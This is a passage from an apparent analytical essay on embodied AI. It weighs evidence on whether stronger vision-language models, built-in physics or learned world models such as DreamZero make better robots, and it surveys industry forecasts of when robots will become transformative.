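The second prediction was that stronger models would make better robots. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM4VLA* by turning nine vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) into robot policies in the same way. Each model got a small add-on, under 1% of its size, that converts its internal state into movements, and all of them trained on the same robot data. The table shows results for five of the nine on three simulated benchmarks. The Calvin score is the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five.

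| Model | Parameters (billions) | Calvin | SimplerEnv | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 | 4.1 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 | 4.0 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 | 4.1 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

On Calvin, the models that were better at answering questions about images were also better at controlling robots. The other two benchmarks showed no apparent relationship. Kosmos-2, a small model from 2023, came first on SimplerEnv and a close second on Libero. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the 31-billion-parameter model did no better overall than the 2-billion-parameter one. Several of the researchers work on the Qwen models, so they had no reason to want this result.

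The SimplerEnv ranking is uncertain. Each score comes from 96 attempts across four tasks, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. Kosmos-2 also leads only because of one task, stacking a cube, where it succeeded 29% of the time and the Qwen models never did. On the other three tasks, it averaged 71%, while Qwen3-VL 8B averaged 78%. Still, if question-answering ability mattered a great deal for these tasks, the models that are better at it should have had a clearer advantage.

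The experiment also found that training the model's image processing matters. When Zhang and colleagues froze that part of the model, so that robot training couldn't change it, success on SimplerEnv fell by about half or more. Freezing the model's representation of words made almost no difference. They then trained a model's image processing on real photographs labelled with robot movements and froze it afterwards, which raised SimplerEnv success from 27.6% to 45.7%. Before robot training, the models can apparently recognise a carrot but not see the details needed to pick it up.

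None of these policies reasons while it works, so the experiment tests whether a model's general ability carries over into movement, not whether thinking before acting helps. The tasks are also short, and none of the nine models is among the strongest reasoning models of 2026. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* found a similarly weak relationship when various models were trained on movements only. When the researchers added written reasoning to the training, the stronger models made better robots more consistently. A stronger model may therefore make a better robot, provided that its training makes use of its greater ability.

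### What embodied-reasoning scores measure

Ordinary question-answering may be the wrong ability to test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines embodied reasoning as the ability to connect objects and spatial concepts to the real world and use them for robotics, and introduces a benchmark for it, ERQA. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 set a record on a mix of 15 such benchmarks, including ERQA. Its scores rose when it had more time to think, and they rose more on questions about images and videos than on pointing to the right place in a picture.

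Higher scores of this kind did not lead to better robot policies in tests by Zhang and colleagues. They trained models on seven sets of embodied tasks, most of them questions and answers, before turning the models into robot policies. One set improved a model's pointing by about 20%, another its spatial understanding by about 15%, and a third its answers about robot recordings by 60%. None of the resulting policies did better on Calvin than the policy built from the original model, and most did slightly worse.

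This seems to contradict Google DeepMind's result, where the model trained for embodied reasoning halved the failures, but the two experiments used their models for different tasks. A planner has to answer questions such as what to do next and whether the last step worked, so a model that answers them better makes a better planner. A policy has to produce movements, and those answers help little with that. Scores on ERQA and similar tests are therefore a useful guide to how well a model will plan for a robot, but a poor guide to how well it will control the robot's movements.

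### A year of faster digital progress

The past year looks like a natural experiment on whether better reasoning makes better robots. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules. It reports that the best score on its Standard harness, the common software through which models play, rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. If reasoning were the main limit on robots, we might expect robots to have improved dramatically in the same months.

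Robots did improve, but no common test covers the period. Xiaomi's humanoid became more reliable at its factory job between March and July, and Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April. In September, Figure reported that pretraining on recordings of people had raised its robot's success rate in unfamiliar homes by about 47 percentage points. This reported gain from data is larger than what written reasoning added to the overall success rate in any of the experiments above.

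Which field improved faster depends on the measure. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 62 points, and the success rate in Xiaomi's factory rose by 8. But the share of failures fell by a factor of 2.7 on ARC-AGI-3 (from 99.5% to 37.3%) and by almost 5 in the factory. Neither comparison means much, because ARC-AGI-3 is a puzzle that models could hardly begin in March, while Xiaomi's robots were doing a fixed job that was already going well.

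A more serious problem is that most robots don't use the models that reason better. ERVLA uses a model with 4 billion parameters, and π0.7 has about 5 billion. Models that small can run fast enough to control a robot, but they reason far less well than the systems that lead ARC-AGI-3. It also takes time to connect a new model to a robot, collect suitable data and run physical tests, so September's gains in reasoning could hardly have appeared in robots by October. Meanwhile, companies were improving hands, sensors and training data, so it is hard to attribute any progress in robots to better reasoning.

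So the year's results are evidence against progress in digital reasoning automatically and immediately improving robots. They don't show what would happen if a robot company made full use of the best reasoning models. To test that, someone could repeat Google DeepMind's planner comparison with each new generation of general models, keeping the robot, the VLA and the tasks the same. If bad plans caused steadily fewer failures with each generation, the second prediction would hold, at least for planners.

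### A breakthrough or better integration

Reasoning already limits robots on some tasks, such as following indirect instructions, looking up facts, remembering where things are, and completing long jobs in which each step depends on the last. It doesn't seem to limit simple picking and placing, balance, or the sort of tidying that π0.5 did as well on its own as when an expert told it what to do at each step. Cooking and furniture assembly probably need much better planning than robots have now, but even a perfect plan for assembling a bookcase is of little use if the robot still needs a person to drive in the screws.

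Where reasoning is the limit, the main problem seems to be integrating existing reasoning into robots, rather than developing a new kind. Models can already plan a meal or explain how a drawer opens, but it is hard to give a robot that ability without losing it in training. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) explains that training a vision-language model on robot movements makes it lose much of its earlier knowledge. Engineers can freeze the original model, but then it adapts poorly to control. They can also keep training it on text and images, but restoring the knowledge it started with takes a lot of data. The paper's method instead merges the parameters of the original and robot-trained models, with no further training.

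Zawalski and colleagues found that their robot forgot how to answer questions in conversation. Mixing images and text back into the training preserved this ability but didn't improve the robot's performance on most of their tasks. The knowledge helped only when a task required it, as in RT-2's Taylor Swift demonstration. The robot trained with the added images and text repeated that demonstration in all four attempts, while the version trained without them failed all four.

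These repairs are training methods, several of which already work in part, and none would count as a breakthrough in the sense defined earlier. Harder jobs could still require one. If a robot could cook a meal when a person chose the steps, but kept failing when the best AI planners chose them, even after proper training on that robot's data, the missing ability would be reasoning itself.

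## Whether robots must learn physics, and how

The original claim also concerns physics. A robot that stacks bowls has to account for weight, friction and momentum. Engineers can build known physical laws into its training, which is called physics-informed learning, or a model can learn physical regularities from recordings and video. If the second approach works well enough, robots may need to learn physics without needing physics-informed learning.

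### Three ways to build physics in

A pendulum shows how the methods differ. It obeys θ'' + (g/l) sin θ = 0, where θ is its angle from the vertical, θ'' is its angular acceleration, g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is its length. Suppose a neural network has to predict the angle at any moment from a few measurements.

One method puts the law in the training loss, the number that training tries to make small:

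Loss = (1/N) Σ (θ̂(tᵢ) − θᵢ)² + λ (1/M) Σ (θ̂''(sⱼ) + (g/l) sin θ̂(sⱼ))²

Here θ̂ is the network's prediction. The first part is its average squared error at the N times tᵢ when somebody measured the angle. The second part is a penalty for breaking the law, weighted by λ and calculated at M other times sⱼ, which need no measurements. For a 1-metre pendulum, g/l is 9.8. If the network predicts an angle of 0.5 radians and an acceleration of −4 radians per second squared, the law gives an acceleration of −9.8 × sin 0.5, or about −4.7. The mismatch is 0.7, and its square, 0.49, goes into the penalty.

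The penalty is most useful where there are no measurements. Without it, a network that has data on only the first swing could predict almost anything for the second. But the penalty makes predictions worse if the law is wrong. This equation leaves out the energy a real pendulum loses to the air, so a large λ would pull the network's predictions away from accurate measurements.

Another method puts the law in the structure of the model, so that the network can't break it. A Lagrangian network doesn't output the motion directly. It learns a single function L, which in classical mechanics is kinetic energy minus potential energy, and a program derives the motion from it:

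d/dt (∂L/∂θ') = ∂L/∂θ

For a pendulum of mass m and length l, the Lagrangian is L = ½ml²θ'² + mgl cos θ. Substituting it into the Euler–Lagrange equation gives the pendulum's law of motion, ml²θ'' = −mgl sin θ. The network only has to find an L that reproduces the measurements, so nobody has to give it that law.

A Hamiltonian network is similar, but learns the total energy H as a function of position q and momentum p. The program then sets q' = ∂H/∂p and p' = −∂H/∂q. H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)q' + (∂H/∂p)p', which is zero because the two terms cancel. The predicted motion therefore conserves the learned H even if it is wrong.

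That guarantee suits planets better than robots, because motors add energy, friction removes it, and a foot changes speed almost instantly when it hits the floor. Engineers can add terms for all of these, but doing so removes much of the guarantee.

The remaining method, and the most important for robots today, is to train a policy in a simulator, which uses the laws of motion to calculate where every part of a robot will be a few milliseconds later. The policy may be an ordinary neural network, with no physics in its loss function or structure.

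### How robots learn to walk in simulation

Teaching a four-legged robot to walk typically goes like this:

1. Engineers give the simulator the length and mass of each part of the robot, the range of each joint and the strength of each motor.
2. The simulator creates thousands of copies of the robot and varies the physical properties. One copy might have a floor friction of 0.4 and a 2 kg load on its back. Another might have a friction of 0.9, weak motors and a 20-millisecond delay in its commands.
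3. The policy receives each copy's joint angles and tilt, and outputs a target position for every joint. The simulator calculates the forces and moves each copy accordingly.
4. A reward function scores the copies, for instance adding points for walking at the requested speed and deducting them for falling or wasting energy.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring actions more likely. The cycle repeats with new random properties until few copies fall.
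6. Engineers load the finished policy onto the real robot.

The random variation in step 2, called domain randomisation, is meant to narrow the sim-to-real gap. Nobody knows the exact friction of the next floor or the exact strength of a worn motor. If the simulated conditions cover a wide enough range, the real ones probably lie within it, and a policy that copes with the whole range should cope with them too. A policy with a short memory can do better, because it can adjust when a foot slips further than usual, which suggests a slippery floor. If the range is too wide, the policy may be too cautious in easy conditions, for example shuffling on carpet because it must also be able to walk on ice.

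Simulation supplies far more practice than real robots could. Figure trained its balance controller in 200,000 parallel simulated environments. Even at real-time speed, these would produce 200,000 hours of practice in one hour, about as much as all the pretraining data Dyna Robotics has collected.

Simulation matters more for legs than for arms. A person can teleoperate an arm, but nobody can keep a humanoid upright by sending it hundreds of motor commands a second. Recordings of people walking show where the limbs went but not what forces a robot's motors would need to apply, so the simulator supplies those forces.

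Walking robots already depend on built-in physics, so the claim is right about them to that extent. But they didn't have to wait for a breakthrough in that physics. It uses Newton's laws, and MuJoCo, a widely used robot simulator, dates from 2012. Running 200,000 simulated copies at once required faster chips but no new physics.

### Why contact is harder

If simulators were as reliable for kitchen tasks as they are for walking, they could close much of the data gap. A simulator that produces 200,000 hours of practice per hour would take about three weeks to produce the 100 million hours that AgiBot's Yao Maoqing thinks robots need. The main obstacle is simulating contact between objects.

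A block sliding across a level surface at speed v stops after a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction. At 1 metre per second, it stops after about 17 centimetres if μ is 0.3 and about 13 centimetres if μ is 0.4. If the block is 5 centimetres wide and the gripper opens to 8 centimetres, the gripper has only 1.5 centimetres to spare on each side, so it will miss if the robot uses the wrong coefficient to predict where the block stops. A camera can't easily distinguish the two surfaces, and a slightly damp patch could account for the difference.

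Friction also has thresholds. It takes 2.9 newtons to start a 1 kg block moving if μ is 0.3, and 3.9 newtons if μ is 0.4, so a push of 3.5 newtons moves the block in the first case but not the second. Each contact can stick, slide or separate, so a hand that touches an object at ten points has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations, and each one leads to different motion. A walking robot has fewer combinations because it usually has only a few feet on a hard floor.

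Walking also leaves more room for error than handling objects does. If a foot slides 4 centimetres too far, the next step can correct it, and one gait may work on many floors. In handling, an action that is safe for one object may ruin another. A robot that can't tell whether a 300-gram glass is wet can squeeze it with 8 newtons, which is enough to hold it wet or dry. Randomised practice with glasses would encourage the robot to grip that hard, but the same force might crush a ripe tomato.

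Engineers can use real measurements to correct a simulator. This is easiest if the simulator is differentiable, meaning that it also calculates how its prediction would change if each input changed. Suppose the friction coefficient μ is set to 0.3 and the simulator predicts a slide of 17 centimetres, but the block stops after 15. Near that point, raising μ by 0.01 shortens the predicted slide by 0.57 centimetres. The program therefore raises μ to about 0.335, and a second correction brings it to the correct value, 0.34. Chen and colleagues count differentiable simulators among the main approaches to physics-informed AI. The method works well for one block on one table, but a robot in a kitchen would have to repeat it for every new object, and an object such as a sponge needs more than one number to describe it.

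A robot often doesn't need to know in advance where the block will stop, because its gripper can follow the block using a camera. Accurate prediction matters most when the robot can't see the object, can't react in time or can't try again. Even with a camera, a robot can still fail, as happened on the real Push-T table.

### Planning with a learned world model

A learned world model replaces the simulator's equations with a network trained on video. One of the best known is V-JEPA 2, from Meta, where LeCun then worked. During training, the program hides parts of a video. An encoder turns the video into lists of numbers, and the model predicts the list for the hidden part instead of its pixels. The list can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact ripples in a sink. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours of internet video. That is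 about 60 times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake.

Internet video doesn't show what a particular robot's commands will do. The researchers therefore trained an action-conditioned version, V-JEPA 2-AC, on 62 hours of robot recordings from a public dataset called DROID. It chooses movements by planning, roughly as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, and does the same for a picture of the goal.
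2. A program proposes many short sequences of movements. For each one, the model predicts the list of numbers that the camera image would give afterwards.
3. The program picks the sequence whose predicted list, ẑ, is closest to the goal's list, z*. In other words, it minimises the distance ‖ẑ − z*‖.
4. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that robots using its method could grasp and move objects in places that were not in the training data, without training for the particular tasks. The method used 62 hours of robot data, less than 1% of the amount used to train π0.

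But the researchers supplied the subgoals, so the robots didn't have to work out the order of the steps. Grasping also requires little physical prediction, because a firmly held object moves with the hand. Sliding the object or knocking it into place would be a much harder test of the method.

LeCun is confident that this approach will win. In *Yann LeCun's $1B Bet Against LLMs*, a video about his work, he calls VLAs "doomed". The narrator adds that models that take this approach have so far demonstrated significantly less on robots than VLAs have, and shows π0.7, a VLA, peeling a zucchini.

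Other researchers do predict the pixels. The blog post *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* admits that predicting them minutes or hours ahead looks extremely hard and unnecessary. Its author nevertheless came to expect that video models will do better in the short term, partly because predicting the next frames is a clear task, much like predicting the next word.

### Predicting video and movement together

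Some of the newest robot policies, unlike VLAs, start from a video-generation model. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* calls them world action models. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, present one of NVIDIA's own, DreamZero. It has 14 billion parameters and splits the problem in two:

p(v, a | h) = p(v | h) × p(a | v, h)

Here h is the instruction and everything the robot has sensed so far, v is the next stretch of video, and a is the movements that go with it. The first factor describes how the scene should look as the robot does its job. The second describes which movements would reproduce what the video shows. A single network learns both by flow matching, the method that π0 uses for movements alone.

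DreamZero generates one future and acts it out without comparing the results of different actions, so it doesn't plan in LeCun's sense. After each stretch of movement, real camera images replace the generated ones, so errors in the video don't accumulate.

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of teleoperation from 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. The recordings averaged 4.4 minutes and about 42 subtasks each, whereas most robot datasets repeat the same short task many times. For comparison, the researchers further trained two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, on the same 500 hours. Both had already trained on thousands of hours of robot data. The researchers ran a second comparison on a different robot, using DROID.

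| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, familiar tasks: progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Two-armed robot, new tasks: progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| One-armed robot, new tasks: progress | 49% | 33% |
| One-armed robot, new tasks: completed | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The new tasks included ironing and untying shoelaces, and all the tests used places and objects that were not in the 500 hours. Versions of the two VLAs without earlier robot data made almost no progress on the two-armed robot. Pretraining on video therefore seems to have helped more than thousands of hours of robot data, which is good evidence that regularities learned from video help robots.

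The size of the advantage is less certain. Most of the table measures progress, not completed tasks, and the only success rates come from 40 attempts per model. DreamZero completed nine, GR00T five and π0.5 three, so luck could explain much of the gap. DreamZero is also about four times the size of π0, the model that π0.5 builds on. The researchers matched the batch size and the number of training steps, but each step takes more computing for a larger model.

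Ye and colleagues trace most of DreamZero's failures to the video it generates. The robot accurately carries out the movement in the video, but that movement is wrong. A larger video model gave better predictions and better actions. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks robots mainly lack physical prediction, since it suggests that better prediction would directly improve the robot. But nobody built physical laws into DreamZero, so the result is evidence for learned physics.

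Ten to 20 minutes of video of people or another robot doing new tasks, with no record of the motor commands, also improved DreamZero's performance on those tasks by over 42% in relative terms. The model adapted to a different type of robot after 30 minutes of recordings. That is a step towards a pretrained AI that could work out how to use a robot it had never encountered, which Vincent Sitzmann of MIT calls a "decades-out goal" in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*.

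Speed remains a weakness. DreamZero first needed 5.7 seconds to generate 1.6 seconds of movement. Engineering and newer data-centre chips cut that to 0.15 seconds, which is still long enough for a dropped glass to fall 11 centimetres.

*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more reserved conclusion. The Huawei-led team, which makes neither DreamZero nor π0.5, tested both kinds of model in simulation with altered lighting, layouts and instructions. The best video-based models succeeded 82.2% of the time on LIBERO-Plus and 74.2% on a two-armed benchmark. π0.5 was about as robust on some tasks, but needed much more varied robot data. The video-based models also took at least 4.8 times as long as π0.5 for each update.

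ERVLA, the model that learned from written reasoning, scored 86.9% on LIBERO-Plus without video generation. Different teams ran the two tests, so the difference of about 5 points means little, but ERVLA's score shows that video prediction isn't the only way to make a policy robust. These benchmarks also changed how things looked and how people described them, rather than how heavy or slippery they were, so a model could do very well on them even if it had learned physics poorly.

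Some newer models learn to predict video during training but can skip that step when the robot runs. One of them, Fast-WAM, takes 190 milliseconds per update, while π0 takes 73. Zhang and colleagues at Huawei note that such models do slightly worse than the best model that generates video while the robot runs. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning to predict, and much less from making predictions while the robot works, which matches what ERVLA showed about written reasoning.

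### Laws or surface patterns

A convincing video doesn't prove that the model behind it has learned a physical law. Suppose the training videos show blocks that start sliding at 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second, with a friction coefficient of 0.3. A model that has learned that stopping distance grows with the square of speed will predict about 1.5 metres for a block that starts at 3 metres per second. A model that only copies the most similar example will predict less than 40 centimetres. The two models might be indistinguishable at any speed in the training data.

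Many tests of video models can't detect this difference. *WorldModelBench* (2025) awards one point for each of five rules:

- Objects don't move without a force.
- Solid objects don't deform strangely.
- Liquids flow naturally.
- Objects don't pass through each other.
- Nothing floats in defiance of gravity.

A video in which the block stops after 13 centimetres instead of 17 would get full marks. These rules catch gross errors, but a robot can fail because of much smaller ones.

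*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) made the scoring more detailed. It describes the expected physical outcome for each of 250 prompts and uses human judgments of videos from eight models. Each model gets a separate score for each of 13 laws, covering solid objects, fluids and light, so the results could show that a model handles collisions well and liquids badly. But a person watching a video would probably not notice those 4 centimetres either.

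The prompt can also state the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model may show an apple falling either because of the physics of the scene or simply because the text said that the apple falls.

Tests that change one physical quantity and measure the response are more relevant to robots, because every robot action is an intervention. Two papers from November 2026 take this approach. *PhysResponse* (2026) tests video generators with controlled interventions, and *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) examines their forced response, an engineering term for how something moves under an outside force. For a block on a frictionless surface, doubling the force should double the acceleration, and doubling the mass should halve it. A model can generate a plausible video of a sliding block and still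 get these ratios wrong.

How much a robot needs to learn general physical laws depends on where it works. Objects in a kitchen rarely move faster than a couple of metres per second, so a model that has seen enough examples at those speeds may never need the general law. It struggles instead with unusual combinations of properties, such as a heavy object that looks light.

A model that learns physics from data may also learn it differently than a person does. Liu and Wu, in a post for Communications of the ACM, describe research in which neural networks learned many physical concepts, but in a different order from children. They call teaching robots physical laws through data "the immediate barrier" to everyday use. They therefore agree with the original claim that physics is important, but they propose to teach it mainly through examples of interaction generated in a virtual environment.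 The laws would then be built into the simulator rather than the robot's model.

### Levine's reply

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks robot models should start with robot data and add video, whereas world action models do the reverse. In The Peterman Post's interview *Sergey Levine*, he compares a robot model to a trainee pilot. A flight simulator helps the pilot even if it is unrealistic, because the pilot already knows how the physical world works and can fill in what is missing. Similarly, someone who has used a salt shaker doesn't need to study a cook's muscles when watching the cook add salt. For the same reason, Levine expects a model with plenty of physical experience to make better use of video and simulation.

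He has some evidence from his colleagues, who took models trained on different amounts of robot data, added videos of people, and examined how the models represented both. Models trained on little robot data represented people and robots separately, while those trained on a lot of data from many robots grouped the recordings by task, whether a person or a robot was doing it.

This shows that robot data can help a model connect human video with robot actions. The experiment didn't include a model that started with video, so it doesn't show that starting with video is worse. DreamZero started with video, and with 500 hours of robot data it beat VLAs that had thousands.

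The two sides should disagree about whether the advantage of starting with video will last. If Levine is right, it will shrink as robot data accumulates. This may already have happened at his own company, Physical Intelligence. In *Would “The Great Parallel” for Embodied AI Come True?*, charlottexia reports that the company spent some time betting that world models would do far better than VLAs on new tasks. They did at first, but the company's VLA caught up as more data came in. If the account is accurate, it is the best evidence that data can replace a world model, because the same company compared the two as its data grew. However, the account is second-hand, and the comparison deserves a proper publication.

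Levine also makes a practical argument in Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026). He says many researchers work on simulation and video because they assume they can't get enough real data. He thinks collecting it is an ordinary industrial job, no harder than building a house or a bridge, and easier than inventing technology to avoid it. His company has chosen to collect real data, so he would be expected to say this, but the earlier calculation for a fleet of 10,000 robots suggests that collecting enough is at least possible.

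He thinks researchers will need both new inventions and more data, and he expects the two to alternate, with perhaps ten times as much data making new research possible and that research showing what to collect next. He also told The Peterman Post that the last few percentage points of reliability will take new methods. But he wants to build on today's foundation models, and he doesn't mention built-in physics as what is missing.

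One of Levine's examples suggests that robots also lack common sense. A robot washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away. It handled the plate well enough but failed to treat it as dirty again. Levine thinks this sort of common sense becomes the harder problem as basic movement improves.

Levine's company also uses prediction. In the T-shirt demonstration described earlier, its model worked out the arm movements from a generated picture of the next stage of the fold. DreamZero works in a very similar way, but generates a video instead of one picture. Levine disagrees with the world-model camp mostly about what a model should learn first and how much of its ability should come from video.

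In *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides overlook a data problem. In their view, plenty of useful data already exists, such as internet video, human motion and simulated attempts, but nobody has a good way to turn it into training signals for robots. DreamZero's improvement after a few minutes of human video suggests that this is possible, at least when the video shows the same task the robot has to do.

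### Walking, rigid objects and soft objects

Built-in physics is close to necessary for teaching robots to walk, because nothing else provides so much practice so cheaply. A humanoid that learned entirely from real falls would need frequent repairs. Built-in physics isn't necessary in principle, since a network trained on recordings from a large fleet of walking robots might one day predict a fall as well as a simulator does. But engineers have little reason to wait for that when the simulator already works.

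Built-in physics helps robots handle rigid objects, but data can often replace it. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key in a lock with no law of friction in its training. Physics should help most when the robot has only one chance, such as when it pulls a plate from the bottom of a stack. It should also help when an object's appearance is misleading. Researchers could measure how much it helps by training two copies of a policy on the same real recordings, adding simulated practice to only one, and testing both on pairs of objects that look alike but differ in mass or friction. If the performance gap closed as the recordings increased, that would show that data can replace built-in physics.

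Robots can already fold cloth, even though soft objects are much harder to simulate than rigid ones and might seem to be where robots most need better physics. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a block, while a cloth modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500 just for its shape, and its stiffness varies with the fabric and the damp. Yet Dyna's robots fold towels for paying customers, and VLAs fold shirts. Folding a towel leaves room for error because the towel lies still when the robot lets go, a bad fold is easy to undo, and a small crease doesn't matter.

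Robots have less room for error with water and loose laces, as the failures at watering plants and lacing shoes showed. More recordings might still fix both problems. But spilled water doesn't go back into the can, so the robot has to predict where the water will go. Simulating water or a loose lace accurately enough for millions of practice attempts is also far harder than simulating legs. If robots do need a breakthrough in physics-informed learning, they probably need it for tasks like these.

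## Forecasts of when embodied AI becomes transformative

Forecasters disagree widely about how quickly today's robots will improve. In January 2026 the head of NVIDIA expected humanoids to reach human-level ability within the year, while Rodney Brooks expects their hands to remain far worse than a person's for at least a decade. Forecasts differ partly because forecasters have different beliefs about what robots still need.

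### How prerequisites change a date

Suppose better reasoning, better physical prediction and better hands each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, independently of one another. The chance of having what a household robot needs by then is 12.5% (0.5³) if it needs all three advances, and 87.5% (1 − 0.5³) if any one of them is enough.

Suppose the chance that a particular advance arrives within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/10), which gives 50% after ten years. For someone who thinks robots need all three advances, the median arrival time is the solution to (1 − 2^(−t/10))³ = 0.5, which is about 23 years, or 2049. For someone who thinks any one advance is enough, it is a little over three years, or early 2030. Their median dates are almost 20 years apart even though they agree about how fast each field is moving.

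Real advances are unlikely to be independent. A financial crash would delay all three, and AI that could do research might deliver all three together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared cause like these makes all three succeed or fail together, with even odds of each, and that they are otherwise independent. The chance of getting all three rises to 31% (half of 50% plus half of 12.5%), and the chance of getting at least one falls to 69%. If the three always succeeded or failed together, both chances would be 50%, and the number of advances robots need would no longer matter.

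The advances could also be negatively correlated. If progress from robot data drew money away from research on hands and physics, the chance of at least one advance by 2036 would rise, but the chance of getting all of them by then would fall.

This helps explain why people who expect digital AI to solve robotics are optimistic. They can accept that robots need many separate advances and still expect them soon, because they think digital AI will produce them all.

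### What a "ChatGPT moment" would be

Many robotics companies forecast a "ChatGPT moment", named after the 2022 chatbot that made language models popular. 董 reports that six speakers at the Shanghai forum in July 2026 estimated how far away it was. Yao Maoqing of AgiBot said two years. Zhao Zihao, who runs the start-up Sunday Robotics, said no more than three. Ma Yecheng of Dyna Robotics said four, Zhang Zhengyou of Tencent three to five, Ren Zhiyi of Physical Intelligence four to five, and Danfei Xu of Georgia Tech five. The median is four years, or mid-2030, using the middle of each range.

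Five of the six work for companies with robots, models or data to sell. Xu, the academic, gave the longest estimate. AgiBot and the data company that Yao chairs hosted the event, so the six were not a random sample of roboticists. Ren added that he would have said ten years before he joined Physical Intelligence. He may have seen evidence there that outsiders lack, or absorbed his colleagues' optimism.

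Yao meant the out-of-the-box robot described earlier, which would still fail at 20% to 30% of common tasks. The other speakers may have meant a better or worse robot.

The forecasters disagree more about prerequisites than about dates. Yao thinks the timing depends mainly on data. Zhang said robotics still has no common design comparable to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. But he warned against waiting for any single model or source of data, and expects progress to come from steady work on data, deployment, recovery from failure, simulation and hardware.

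Wang Xiaogang, chairman of the Chinese start-up ACE Robotics, predicts an even earlier date in Reuters' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026). He says world models and better data collection will bring that moment by the end of 2027. He expects broad commercial use to take another four to five years, which means 2031 or 2032.

Wang has an interest in predicting an early breakthrough. ACE raised over $100 million in the first half of 2026 and wants to go public as soon as the rules allow. Chinese companies typically need at least three fiscal years of operation before they can list, and ACE was founded in July 2025, so his predicted breakthrough would come shortly before the company could list.

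He says that the whole industry has collected only about 100,000 hours of data, although Dyna alone claims twice that. The two figures probably cover different things, since Dyna's total includes internet video and recordings of people. Wang expects ACE to collect tens of millions of hours within two years by putting light sensors on production-line workers. This is conceivable, since about 5,600 people working 1,800 hours a year would produce 20 million hours in that time. It is less clear how well a robot can learn from recordings of human bodies.

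Reuters also quotes Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, whose shares had just surged on their Shanghai debut. He expects a dramatic breakthrough in two to three years at the earliest. This gives only the earliest date, so a breakthrough in 2040 would also be consistent with his forecast.

### NVIDIA's different answers

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the ChatGPT moment for robotics was "just around the corner" (AAP, *CES 2025*, 2025). A year later, a company press release quoted him as saying that this moment had arrived (Fortune, 2026). Asked that same week when humanoids would match human-level ability, he answered "This year" (Jacobs, *Jensen Huang is calling it*, 2026).

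Huang's forecast for factories is more modest. Nellis (2025), in *Nvidia CEO*, reports that in March 2025 Huang expected wide use of humanoids in manufacturing within five years, because factory tasks are well defined, take place in controlled surroundings and have a value that is easy to calculate. In the old talk covered by NDTV Profit, he only hoped that new factories would be "highly robotic" within ten years.

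NVIDIA profits from enthusiasm about robots, but robots, cars and drones together currently bring in only about 3% of its revenue. That is roughly $10 billion a year, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in Michael Parekh's newsletter.

NVIDIA's executives also disagree about what is missing. Huang blames hands, motors and the lack of touch, and expects walking to improve first, then grasping, then fine dexterity. Rev Lebaredian, a vice-president, said that people at the frontier of the field believe they already have the basic ingredients, according to Antena 3's *Roboți cu abilități similare oamenilor vor apărea anul acesta, spune CEO-ul Nvidia*. But Deepu Talla, the vice-president in charge of robotics, told reporters in Seoul on 9 November 2026 that precise work with five fingers needs considerable further research because the robot's "brain" isn't good enough yet, according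 to 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"[인터뷰]*. With seven weeks of the year left, Talla was in effect conceding that Huang's forecast for 2026 would fail.

### Forecasts for particular places

François Candelon and Asséo give a date for each kind of workplace instead of making the ChatGPT comparison. They estimate that robots will handle objects on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and provide general help at home within 10 to 15. They say robots already do cleaning and inspection at scale. Candelon is a partner in a private equity firm, and Asséo has the robotics interests mentioned earlier. They wrote after a week of visits to robot companies in China. Investors who mainly wanted to excite buyers would probably have predicted household robots sooner than 2036 to 2041, so the household forecast deserves more trust than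 the assembly-line forecast.

Robert Playter, speaking in January 2026 as chief executive of Boston Dynamics, which sells robots to industry, was more optimistic about homes. Antena 3 quotes him as expecting robots in factories between 2028 and 2030, and probably another five years before they become truly accessible in homes.

In September 2025, Brooks considered a different goal, that humanoids will step into any manual job and do it as well as a person and more cheaply. He wrote that expecting this "any time within decades is pure fantasy thinking". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) put a date on part of this forecast, predicting that the dexterity of deployed robots "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also predicted that walking humanoids will be unsafe near people without new types of mechanism. His company's wheeled robots compete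 with humanoids for investors' money.

The table converts these forecasts into calendar years.

| Forecaster | Made | What is supposed to happen | When | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | March 2025 | Wide use of humanoids in manufacturing | By early 2030 | Well-defined tasks in controlled places |
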